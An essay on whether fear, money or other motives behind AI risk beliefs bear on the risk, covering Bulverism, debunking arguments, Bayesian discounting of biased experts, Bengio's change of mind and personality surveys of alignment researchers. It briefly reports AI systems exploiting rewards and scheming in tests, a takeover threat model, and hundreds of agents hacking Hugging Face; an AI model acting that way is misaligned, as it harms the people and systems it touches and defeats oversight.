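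Some past warnings of disaster were wrong, and others were right. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did kill people in that decade, but far fewer, partly because farmers adopted more productive crops. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might make the space shuttle *Challenger* unsafe to launch. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died.

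Some warnings are hard to judge even in hindsight. Programmers spent years repairing software that they feared would fail at the start of 2000. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. Nobody has a full list of technical warnings, and people remember the spectacular ones, so a handful of cases can't show what percentage of warnings prove right.

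Cegłowski opens his talk with the physicists who wondered, before the first atomic test, whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They took the fear seriously, and they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that it wouldn't happen. Nobody has a theory of AI good enough for a calculation like that.

The ozone layer is a more useful precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage it. Manufacturers disputed this for years, but other scientists could check the mechanism step by step, and in 1985 a British team reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. Researchers have checked some early steps of the argument about AI in the same way, by showing that systems exploit their rewards and sometimes scheme in tests. They have not checked the later steps, from misbehaviour to takeover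 and extinction, in this way, and the complaint by Barnett and colleagues is hardest to answer there.

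## The reply that motives do not settle whether the risk is real

AI risk advocates can reply to all of these explanations that AI could still be dangerous even if fear, money or religious longing led people to believe it is. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* wrote that the danger of building a superintelligence nobody can reliably control doesn't depend on whether Hinton, Bengio and the others "were held as a baby". Another recalled an acquaintance telling them at the start of the covid pandemic that they looked well and would be healthier if they didn't think about it too much. That advice may have helped with anxiety, but it had no bearing on how dangerous the virus was.

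The reply is logically right, because people can come to a true belief for a silly reason. A man might believe his brakes are worn because of a horoscope, and a mechanic might then find that they are. Rejecting his belief because it came from a horoscope would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

### Bulver and the bank balance

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar who wrote the Narnia books, named a common form of this mistake after Ezekiel Bulver, a man he invented. In the passage, which Worldview Bulletin quotes, Bulver is five when he overhears his parents arguing. His father says, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together greater than the third, which his mother could check with a ruler. Instead she replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he will never need to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is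 wrong and then explain the error.

Lewis's remedy was to check whether a belief is wrong before asking why someone holds it. He imagines a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can't settle the matter by studying the man's mind. In the extract that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, Lewis says the only way to find out is to "work through the sum yourself". If the sum is wrong, it then makes sense to ask why the man got it wrong.

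Lewis accepted that beliefs have causes. In a later part of the essay, quoted by a reader of A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he describes a reason as a special kind of cause. Bulverists try to show that their opponents have only ordinary causes for their beliefs, while they themselves have reasons. Most people have both. An alignment researcher may have first heard about AI risk from a boyfriend and accepted it years later because of an argument about machines and their goals. A critic who mentions only the boyfriend leaves out the argument, which is the part that bears on whether the risk is real.

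But the bank balance example makes Lewis's rule look easier to follow than it is, because the accounts can be inspected and the sum has one right answer. Suppose the man keeps no accounts and says that, after many years of handling money, he has a strong sense of being well off. Nobody can check that by doing a calculation. His habit of wishful thinking is then one of the few things a listener has to go on, and the listener would be foolish to ignore it.

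### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Philosophers call this second kind of argument a debunking argument. Someone who makes one claims that a belief lacks support because whatever produced it does not track the truth. In *Irrelevant Influences*, the philosopher Katia Vavova (2016) asks when such an argument should make people less confident in their own beliefs.

In one of her cases, a real one, G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, apparently because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

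The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in this position could keep their beliefs. If their reasons are good, they can count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to the right answer. This is the most general form of the advocates' reply, and Vavova thinks it goes too far. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnotist has no effect on which city is the capital.

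Vavova then imagines an experiment. A woman watches a video, reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and becomes convinced that they do. The experimenters then email her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues, and that everyone who saw the cues read the data as the cues suggested. They won't tell her which half she was in. She now has a 50% chance of having misread the data. She can't work out which group she was in by remembering how convincing the data looked, because they would have looked convincing either way.

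The experimenter might also have been influenced by hidden cues at some point, but she has no evidence that she was, so she has no reason to change her mind. Vavova's principle follows from this difference. People should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. The woman therefore can't argue that because pets do help and she believes they do, she must have been in the lucky half.

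Vavova considers a stricter rule, under which people would have to doubt any belief until they had independent proof of their own reliability. She rejects it because nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once. AI risk advocates therefore don't have to prove that they are free of neurosis before they trust their own reasoning, and a critic who wants them to doubt it must first produce evidence of a bias.

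Cohen did have such evidence, in Vavova's view. He thought the two universities were equally good, so one of them had probably misled its students, and it could have been his. He could have kept his opinion if he had known, say, that Harvard's students followed their leading philosopher because he was charismatic, while Oxford's leading philosopher was dull. The same reasoning applies to someone who came to fear AI through Yudkowsky's essays. If she thinks she would have dismissed the danger after training in an ordinary computer science department, among people just as clever and well informed, she should be less sure of her view. The computer scientists should be less sure of theirs too, unless one side has reason to think the other's training was worse.

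The principle doesn't determine how much less sure people should be, or even in which direction they should move their estimates. People can't correct for an influence unless they know how it affected their beliefs. A researcher may learn that she is unusually anxious without learning whether the anxiety raised her estimate of the risk or made her avoid thinking about the worst scenarios. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) calls it a "gray case" when such a discovery gives people reason to worry about a belief but doesn't justify giving it up.

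### Discounting other people's opinions

Most critics of AI risk advocacy want to know how seriously to take someone else's beliefs, rather than to examine their own. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015) sets out the reasoning they use, which is that if a person is biased about a question, we should put less confidence in what that person reports. This conclusion is about how much to trust the report, not whether it is true. Ballantyne defines bias as a tendency to go wrong, so a biased person may still be right on any given occasion.

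The hard part of the argument is showing that someone is biased. A critic might reason that AI isn't dangerous, but Hinton says it is, and since he is neither ignorant nor stupid, he must be biased. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal. Like Bulver, the critic starts by assuming that the other person is wrong, and anyone could use the same reasoning against people who know far more than they do.

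A critic is more justified in explaining a belief by psychology when the evidence against it is overwhelming. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen photographs of the Earth from space, so a lack of evidence can't explain what they believe. But nobody has evidence of that quality about what future AI will do.

A more widely useful method is to point to something that usually distorts judgement. Ballantyne borrows an example about a high-school music contest. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because parents tend to overrate their children. But Ballantyne adds that if the father also judges music contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students, being Aksel's father is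 no longer enough reason to discount his opinion. So before you dismiss someone, you have to look for facts that might offset the bias, and people seldom do this for their opponents.

Nate Soares works at MIRI, and a listener may fairly discount his estimate of the risk a little for that reason, much as they might discount what Aksel's father says about Aksel. A long record of accurate forecasts would offset this discount. Sacrifices like Kokotajlo's would not, because they are evidence of sincerity, and Aksel's father is also sincere.

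People also argue that one side must be biased, and that they know it isn't theirs because they have examined their own minds. Psychologists have found that introspection is a poor way to detect bias. We tend to judge other people's bias by their behaviour and our own by introspection, but a biased judgement feels the same as a fair one to the person making it. We also overrate ourselves. In one survey that Ballantyne cites, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

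He compares the problem to flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where a pilot may be short of oxygen without noticing. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her even if they are nonsense. Rechecking them won't help, so she needs an oxygen detector. Early researchers learned about this effect by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Once, onlookers let some air back in after seeing that two of them had turned blue, and one of the subjects noted indignantly that "some bastard has turned tap".

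Valentine tells a similar story in the thread under his post. Researchers had reported that cold water in one ear made certain patients give up absurd beliefs for a few minutes, and that the patients later denied having done so. Yudkowsky tried it and reported that he hadn't changed his mind about anything notable. Other people had to point out that he would have said the same thing if the water had affected him as it did the patients.

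### Arguments, testimony and judgement calls

These methods apply to people's reports, but much of what advocates offer is argument, which anyone can check regardless of who makes it. Stuart Russell's argument about the coffee-fetching robot would be just as good if someone very frightened had thought of it. A listener who understands the argument and finds no mistake in it doesn't need to know anything about Russell.

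The reliability of testimony, such as Coxon's report of what AI executives admit in private, depends heavily on whether the speaker is honest, careful and calm.

A p(doom) is mostly a judgement call, which makes it somewhat like testimony. Alexander gives reasons for his, and readers can check each one, but a figure of 20% rather than 4% doesn't follow from them. He gets the number by weighing many considerations at once, and nobody else can repeat the weighing. A reader who adopts his figure is trusting his judgement, so evidence that his judgement leans towards alarm would be relevant.

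The line between argument and testimony also depends on the listener. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes reading several rival accounts of ancient history that each seemed practically proven, though some had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about the subject and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed instead of trusting his own reaction to books about Venus being a comet. Many people are in the same position with AI. They can follow the argument about the robot, but they can't tell whether an expert would find a flaw in it. They are persuaded because Hinton and Bengio looked for flaws and were still worried. For these listeners the argument works partly as testimony, so Hinton's and Bengio's reliability matters again.

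Bias can also affect which arguments people hear. If someone offered nine sound reasons for alarm and left out six sound reasons for calm, a listener who checked all nine would still be misled. Valentine suspected something like this when he wrote that the community's fear might affect which of its reasonable arguments it emphasized. Ballantyne notes that a sensible juror expects a lawyer to find experts who favour her side, and may discount them for that reason even if each expert is fair. In both cases, the remedy is to look for the missing arguments, which doesn't require a psychological explanation of anyone's views.

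### How much an alarm is worth

A made-up example shows how much a bias should matter when people do rely on experts' word. Suppose a listener thinks a new technology has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and then consults an expert chosen at random. An honest expert raises the alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't.

When the expert raises the alarm, the listener should multiply her odds that the danger is real by 4. This number is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an alarm if the danger is real (0.8) divided by the probability if it is not (0.2). Her initial probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, so her new odds are 8 to 98, or a probability of about 7.5%. Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 technologies that look equally risky are truly dangerous. Honest experts would raise the alarm about 16 of those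 20 and 196 of the 980 harmless ones, so they would be right in 16 of 212 cases, or about 7.5%.

Suppose a critic proves that half the experts would raise the alarm whatever they found. If the danger is real, all of that half and 80% of the others will raise it, or 90% of experts overall. If the danger isn't real, 60% will. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 divided by 0.6, which is 1.5, so an alarm now raises the listener's estimate only from 2% to about 3%. If every expert would raise the alarm regardless, hearing one leaves her estimate at 2%.

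| Experts who would raise the alarm regardless | Chance of an alarm if the danger is real | Chance of an alarm if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate after one alarm | Her estimate after three independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 7.5% | 57% |
| Half | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3% | 6% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2% | 2% |

A critic who completely discredits an expert's alarm only returns the listener to her starting estimate of 2%, because this removes evidence of danger without adding evidence of safety. To go lower, she would need evidence of safety, such as the silence of an honest expert who had looked into the matter. That silence is a quarter as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so it would lower her estimate to about 0.5%. A biased expert's alarm could lower her estimate only if biased experts raised the alarm more often about harmless technologies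 than about dangerous ones, and neither fear nor greed seems likely to make them do that.

Still, a fall from 7.5% to 3% is large, and after three alarms the fall is from 57% to 6%. Advocates often cite open letters and surveys of researchers. When they do, they are asking people to rely on the signatories' judgement, so they can't also say that the signatories' biases are irrelevant.

The example assumes the 2%, although much of the disagreement about AI is over what someone should think before taking experts' views into account, and only arguments about AI itself can settle that. If the listener got her 2% partly from experts, debunking them would lower it too. Real experts also give numbers and reasons instead of a plain yes or no, and a bias might raise someone's estimate by half without making that person warn about everything.

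The most important omission is that experts influence one another. The figures for three alarms assume that each expert reached a conclusion separately. If the second and third had simply believed the first, three alarms would be no stronger evidence than one, and the estimate would stay at 7.5% even though all three were honest. Many people in the rationalist community learned the case for AI risk from the same few writers, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations would be. Bengio's remark that he and Hinton reached their conclusions without talking to each other therefore matters. Nobody has measured how many experts would raise the alarm regardless, or how much they copy one another, so the example doesn't show how far to discount the actual warnings.

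### Was Valentine's argument Bulverism?

One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* said that the talk of trauma was too much like Bulverism. Valentine denied this and said he hoped both sides could name clear signs of whether he was right or wrong, and check them later.

Another commenter described the charge as a pattern in which a group makes an argument, and a critic assumes it is wrong because of something about the group, then concludes that it fails. The commenter thought Valentine's post went further, since it implied that the group couldn't judge its own argument. They found that uncomfortably close to gaslighting, or manipulating people into doubting their own perceptions, even if he meant well. They also asked how an argument could become wrong once LessWrong took it up, when outsiders make it too.

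That last question would be a good answer to someone who said the danger was imaginary, but Valentine says it is real and probably exaggerated. He also proposed a date for checking, so the charge of Bulverism does not fit well here. It fits his 2022 post much better, because there he treated a reader's demand for an answer as a symptom.

The complaint about gaslighting is harder to dismiss. It can be right to tell people that their judgement may be impaired, as an air traffic controller might tell a pilot, but the controller can see the plane's altitude. Valentine had only his own history, his impressions of other people and a plausible mechanism, and he wrote that he wasn't sure the mechanism was at work at all. By Vavova's standard, he gave the community little more than a possibility of error. That may be enough reason for a member to look into the possibility, but not to lower an estimate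 of the risk by any particular amount.

Valentine was also wrong to say that no argument for doom, however sound, could answer him. A sound argument has a true conclusion, no matter how frightened the person who thought of it. But terrified people might find a bad argument compelling, so their conviction is weak evidence. That is a reason to have the arguments checked by people who don't share the fear.

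Commenters in the thread also disputed why he had picked trauma. One said that even if the forecasts in "AI 2027" turned out to be distorted, there was no reason to "privilege the hypothesis" that trauma had distorted them. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky, who illustrates it with a murder in a city of a million people. The detectives have no leads, and one of them suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it. Nothing connects Snodgrass to the crime, so even discussing him gives him more attention than the evidence justifies.

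Valentine replied that this isn't really a fallacy. Something must have made the detective think of Snodgrass, and unless he drew the name at random, that cause carries information. Valentine thought this was true even if the detective merely hated the man. He added that nobody could start investigating anything if they had to justify each idea before considering it.

He is right that people need to start somewhere and that an experienced detective's hunch is evidence, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose the detective is a thousand times as likely to name the murderer as to name any particular innocent person. The hunch then raises Snodgrass's chance of being guilty from one in a million to about one in a thousand, so he is still almost certainly innocent. If the detective named him out of hatred, the accusation gives us no evidence about the murder.

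Valentine's years in the community and his own breakdown were reason enough to propose trauma as one explanation among several, but they don't show that it is more likely than the others. He told the commenter that he didn't know of another good, detailed model, but others in the thread proposed several rival explanations, such as loneliness. Forecasts can also fail for ordinary reasons. The commenter who raised Bulverism doubted "AI 2027" because it relied on AI systems that reason in internal code instead of words, and the design changes this requires could easily take three years to reach products.

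The commenter who objected to the choice of trauma then asked Valentine to imagine that the same forecast had come from a woman who had never heard of LessWrong. If it failed, would he still blame trauma in the community? Valentine said he would, because he cared less about who made a forecast than about why gloomy ones spread. The commenter pointed out that these are separate questions. If people on LessWrong share the woman's forecast because it frightens them, that may explain why everyone has heard of it, but it can't explain how she arrived at it. Valentine's theory is therefore more useful for judging what the public hears than for judging any forecaster's reasoning.

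### What the reply leaves standing

The reply defeats only the last of the four claims that critics run together, that the risk isn't real because of why people believe in it. People's motives for believing in the risk don't show that AI is safe. AI may still turn out to be safe, but critics need arguments about AI to show that.

An advocate who replies that motives are irrelevant doesn't answer the claims that emotion moves some advocates and that it explains what the community believes. Those claims are about people, and whether they are true doesn't depend on how AI turns out.

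The claim that the community's estimates are exaggerated is the one most worth arguing about. A bias gives outsiders a reason to trust an estimate less, but it doesn't by itself show that the estimate is too high. To show that, a critic would have to establish that the bias pushes estimates upwards, affects a large share of the people who give them, and isn't offset by anything else. The critic would need measurements of the advocates themselves or a record of how their forecasts turned out.

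## The reply that optimists have motives too

If bias is a reason to trust an estimate less, that applies equally to estimates from people who say AI is safe. An engineer who builds AI for a living would like to believe it won't kill anyone, and so would nearly everybody else. Advocates often make this reply in a single line. Yoshua Bengio has discussed it at more length, because he moved from one view to the other within a few months and then described how it felt.

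Bengio's essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) begins by correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying so. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something good for society.

### How Bengio changed his mind

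Bengio began his research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of it as pure science. Around 2019 he read an advance copy of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument and thought it deserved attention, but he hadn't taken in what it meant for him. He kept trying to give neural networks the power of deliberate reasoning.

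He had respectable reasons. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. Designing safety measures for machines nobody could yet picture also seemed hard. He was glad other people studied the problem. He now says he was "somehow looking the other way".

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4, released the following spring, reasoned better still, probably without any fundamental change in design. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply what such systems lacked. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, says he had expected AI to surpass humans in 20 to 100 years but now expects it in 5 to 20. He gives the new range 95% confidence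 there and 90% in the essay, so the figures are rough.

He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told TIME it was like hearing that you have "been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He writes in the essay that most people want to think of themselves as good, so they tend to push such thoughts away or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

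He often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. He felt he could not rationally rule out a catastrophe or ignore his feelings for the boy and for everyone else it might harm. Some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

Before Bengio changed his mind about AI risk, pride in his work made it attractive to stay calm. Love for his grandchild then made the danger hard to dismiss. A hostile reader could use his essay to portray him as a frightened grandfather or as a proud scientist who had spent years in denial. Bengio admits that biases probably still affect his thinking. He asks people with strong views in both camps to examine the feelings behind their certainty, and he objects both to certainty of doom and to ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction.

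He has since judged his earlier self more harshly. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he writes that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" so he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time.

His confession is useful evidence, but he is a convert trying to persuade others to make the same change. His conduct also fits an ordinary response to evidence. Someone with no motive might have ignored the danger in 2019, when AI was weak, and worried about it in 2023, when it was much stronger. His belief that others would find a fix is more suspicious, because it let him carry on without checking whether anyone was close to one, and when he did check, he decided that nobody was.

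### Why people want to be reassured

People who want to be reassured tend to examine unwelcome claims harder than welcome ones, and to stop looking once they reach a comfortable answer. They can do this without lying or choosing to believe something false. Bengio's search for ChatGPT's failures is a small example. The failures were real, but someone hoping to be impressed would have looked for successes first.

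Different motives can have this effect on different people. Income affects those whose pay depends on AI, but it can't explain much about Bengio. According to TIME, industry salaries never tempted him away from the University of Montreal. His career and his idea of himself as someone who did good are more likely motives. The comfort of carrying on as normal affects even people with no connection to AI, such as a couple who have just taken out a 30-year mortgage.

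Competition gives AI company employees another reason to want reassurance. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading AI company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. That could happen even if everyone inside saw the danger clearly. But an employee who believes the company has the risks under control can work with an easier mind than one who thinks it is being reckless.

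Benton also thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A colleague who wanted reassurance could credit Anthropic's care instead. The absence of such an incident fits both explanations, so people can easily believe the one they prefer.

Professional identity is a poor guide to which experts will be reassured, however. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same line of work, after each had spent decades on it. If pride in that work determined their views, they should agree, but only LeCun is unworried. He may be less willing than the others to face an unpleasant thought, or he may find their arguments weak, and we can't tell which from his career.

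Experts can also differ in tone without differing in motive. Bengio cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were discussing whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Similarly, two honest people could both accept a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe but sound opposed because one is trying not to claim too much and the other is preparing for the worst.

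### The bias blind spot

Psychologists have found that people tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, which should worry anyone who attributes the other side's views to psychology. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. The gap was smaller when another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, at 5.05 against 5.85. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found the same tendency.

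Some of these people may have been less biased than average, so the psychologists also tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 students to rate themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. The students then read that most people overrate themselves. Only 24% of the 79 said their ratings were too flattering, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they were too modest.

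The last study was closer to a real dispute. Twenty pairs of strangers took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one person in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In the 15 pairs that showed the expected bias, the people told they had done well rated the test's validity at 4.53 on a seven-point scale, and their partners rated it at 2.13. Everyone then read about people's tendency to favour tests they do well on. People in these pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion (4.30) more than their own score had influenced their own opinion (3.57).

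Most of that gap came from the people who thought they had succeeded. They saw their partners' complaints about the test as wounded pride. People prospering from AI may hear warnings about it similarly, though with so few participants this is only tentative.

A team in Hong Kong later repeated the surveys and the self-rating study with local students and two larger American samples, of 303 and 621 people. The main result held up well, with people again rating themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Of the 621 Americans, only 18% acknowledged that they had overrated themselves. The original students had not claimed to be better than others at avoiding procrastination and similar failings, but people in the larger samples did, by a smaller margin than for bias. The team did not repeat the study with pairs.

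Pronin and colleagues think the blind spot comes partly from vanity and partly from what they call naive realism. People feel that they see things as they are, so when others disagree, they look for something that has distorted the others' view. In early data from Northern Ireland, people on each side of the conflict thought their opponents were more driven by emotion than their own side was. People in bitter disputes therefore often accuse each other of being emotional, and such an accusation is weak evidence about the accused.

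Knowing about biases did not protect the participants who had just read descriptions of them. This matters for the rationalist community, which studies bias, and for its critics, some of whom do so professionally. When Alexander accused Pinker of personal attacks in 2026, Pinker denied it and said that he had mainly offered reasonable arguments. Alexander replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable". One of them may well be right, but each man's confidence in his own fairness is poor evidence, so readers would have to check what Pinker wrote.

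### Judging the other side's motives

People also judge motives by a double standard. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people on both sides of American party politics and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to rate how far a side acted out of love for its own group and how far out of hatred for the other. Each American rated only one party, while the Israelis and Palestinians rated both sides.

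| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Each group said its own side was motivated more by love than by hate, and its opponents more by hate than by love. The Palestinians saw only a slight difference on their own side. These figures don't show that anyone was mistaken, because the study did not measure what actually motivated people. The researchers use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people answer.

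Another 498 Israelis answered questions about a possible peace deal. Those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were somewhat less willing to negotiate (a correlation of –0.23). The researchers also asked 331 Americans about the opposing party and offered some of them money for accurate answers. People who weren't offered money rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those who were offered it rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. The money may have made people think harder, or guess which answer the researchers would count as accurate.

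Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, replicated the basic pattern in samples of 635 and 641 American partisans. They say theirs is the first replication. They did not preregister their studies. They studied only the American parties, so the results from Israelis and Palestinians still rest on the original work. People who felt more threatened by the other party took a more negative view of its motives, but not a more positive view of their own party's.

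None of these participants were arguing about AI, and fear and greed are different motives from love and hate. But both camps in the AI dispute have reason to feel threatened. Advocates think AI companies may get everyone killed, and some developers think advocates want to destroy their industry. If the pattern carries over, those who feel most threatened will offer the least charitable explanations of their opponents' motives and sincerely believe them.

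People also tend to expect someone with several motives to act on the worst one. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* reports this result from an experiment in which 323 people read stories about characters with mixed motives. An Anthropic executive may fear AI, want to be useful and hope to get rich. An observer who notices all three motives will probably give too much weight to the money.

Still, people are sometimes right to suspect their opponents' motives. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) had football fans and supporters of political parties play games in which they could help their own group with or without harming a rival one. Players were generally reluctant to harm the rival group unless a moral difference divided the two. The AI dispute is partly moral, so neither camp can assume that its opponents mean well.

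### Two biases don't cancel out

Pointing out an opponent's bias does not remove one's own. Even if LeCun is in denial, Yudkowsky may still be exaggerating. After explaining away an engineer's optimism, an advocate may even feel more objective without having checked their own estimate of the risk.

An outsider also cannot find the truth by averaging the two sides' estimates. Suppose one camp puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and the other at 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 20%. Another standard method, which multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root, gives about 2.5%. There is no particular reason to think either answer is right. Averaging helps when people's errors are about equally large and point in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that here. One camp could be badly biased and the other only slightly, or both could be wrong in the same direction.

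In his essay, Bengio recommends taking into account all views that are consistent with facts and logic, including those one disagrees with. This is better than averaging the views, because people can give a view less weight when the evidence goes against it. But motives can influence which views people develop and defend, so even a fair-minded listener may hear a distorted selection.

The reply does stop either side from using motives only against the other. The listener in the earlier example starts with an estimate of 2%, which an honest expert's calm would lower to about 0.5%. If half of all experts would stay calm whatever they found, an expert's calm would lower her estimate only to about 1.3%, because she would encounter it 60% of the time even if the danger were real.

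An alarm from this group would still count fully as evidence and raise her estimate to 7.5%, because the biased experts never sound one. Warnings from people with reason to stay calm therefore deserve attention, and Bengio's first warnings were of that kind. The argument weakens once a scientist is known for sounding the alarm, because the rewards for alarm that Ng describes then apply to him too.

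Andreessen therefore can't dismiss safety researchers for being paid by donors while expecting readers to ignore his own firm's investments in technology. The same restriction applies to advocates who say that engineers are in denial. Either side could still argue that the other is *more* biased, but it would need measurements of both camps to support that claim. Pronin and colleagues advise each side to assume that the other is as honest as itself in describing its sentiments, "but not more honest".

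## Are advocates unusually anxious? What personality surveys show

If distress leads people to believe in AI risk, the people who work on it should be more anxious by temperament than everyone else. Psychologists usually measure temperament with the Big Five model of personality, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is how readily a person feels anxiety and other negative emotions. It is a lasting tendency, so a calm person can have a terrible month without becoming neurotic. A person with a high score isn't necessarily ill.

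Two teams have given Big Five tests to people in or near the AI safety world, and they got opposite results.

### Two surveys that disagree

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on two questionnaires posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2024. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran the surveys and promised $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 125 alignment researchers answered one, and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment answered the other. Both groups scored significantly higher than the general population in neuroticism, and the gap was wider than for any other trait. AE Studio offered a sympathetic version of the critics' charge, suggesting that this sensitivity to negative emotion "may be part of what motivates interest in the causes".

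The other results come from the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for the effective altruism movement. Its 2018 edition had an optional section with a personality test, and 1,602 people answered at least some of it. The team that runs the survey didn't publish the scores until 2024, when interest in AE Studio's findings persuaded them to do so. They found that male effective altruists were *less* neurotic than other men of their age, and remarked that people had often predicted the opposite. They reported no such difference for women.

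| | Survey from 2024 | Survey from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists | 1,602 effective altruists |
| Why they answered | Forum posts and a $40 donation to charity | An optional section of the movement's own survey |
| Personality test | A Big Five questionnaire | A different one, with two items for each trait |
| Comparison | One published sample, apparently all Brazilian | Norms split by age and sex |
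| Neuroticism | Higher in both groups | Lower among men |

Only the 2024 survey sampled alignment researchers as a group, so the surveys directly conflict only about effective altruists, many of whom work on malaria or factory farming. But AE Studio used the same method for both groups. If that method produced wrong results for effective altruists, its results for alignment researchers are doubtful too.

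### Why they might disagree

The comparison groups are the first thing to suspect. According to the EA Survey team, the "general population" in the 2024 results seems to have been a sample of Brazilians. People in different countries use these scales somewhat differently, so a gap between Californian programmers and Brazilian adults could come from nationality or language.

AE Studio's two groups also scored above the general population in extraversion and conscientiousness. Neurotic people usually score rather low on both, so it is odd for a group to score high on all three. These communities may really be full of anxious, sociable, well-organized people, or the people in the comparison sample may have rated themselves lower on most traits.

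Age and sex also complicate the comparison. Women usually score higher than men in neuroticism, and young adults higher than older ones. About nine in ten of the alignment researchers were men, which should lower their average relative to a mixed population, but most were under 30, which should raise it. The EA Survey team dealt with this by comparing men in their twenties with other men in their twenties. AE Studio released its anonymized data, so anyone with norms broken down by age and sex could redo its comparison this way.

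But norms can't explain everything. When the EA Survey team compared the two sets of effective altruists directly, those from 2024 still scored higher on neuroticism, as well as on extraversion and agreeableness. The wording of the tests may matter here. The 2018 test measured neuroticism with just two items, "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" (reverse-scored). A test this short is a noisy measure of any one person, but noise tends to blur a difference between groups and wouldn't normally reverse it.

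The wording probably explains the gap in agreeableness. The 2018 test included the item "critical, quarrelsome", and many effective altruists agreed that it described them. The 2024 questionnaire had no such item, so its respondents could appear warm without having to admit to being argumentative. Nobody has compared the neuroticism items in the same way.

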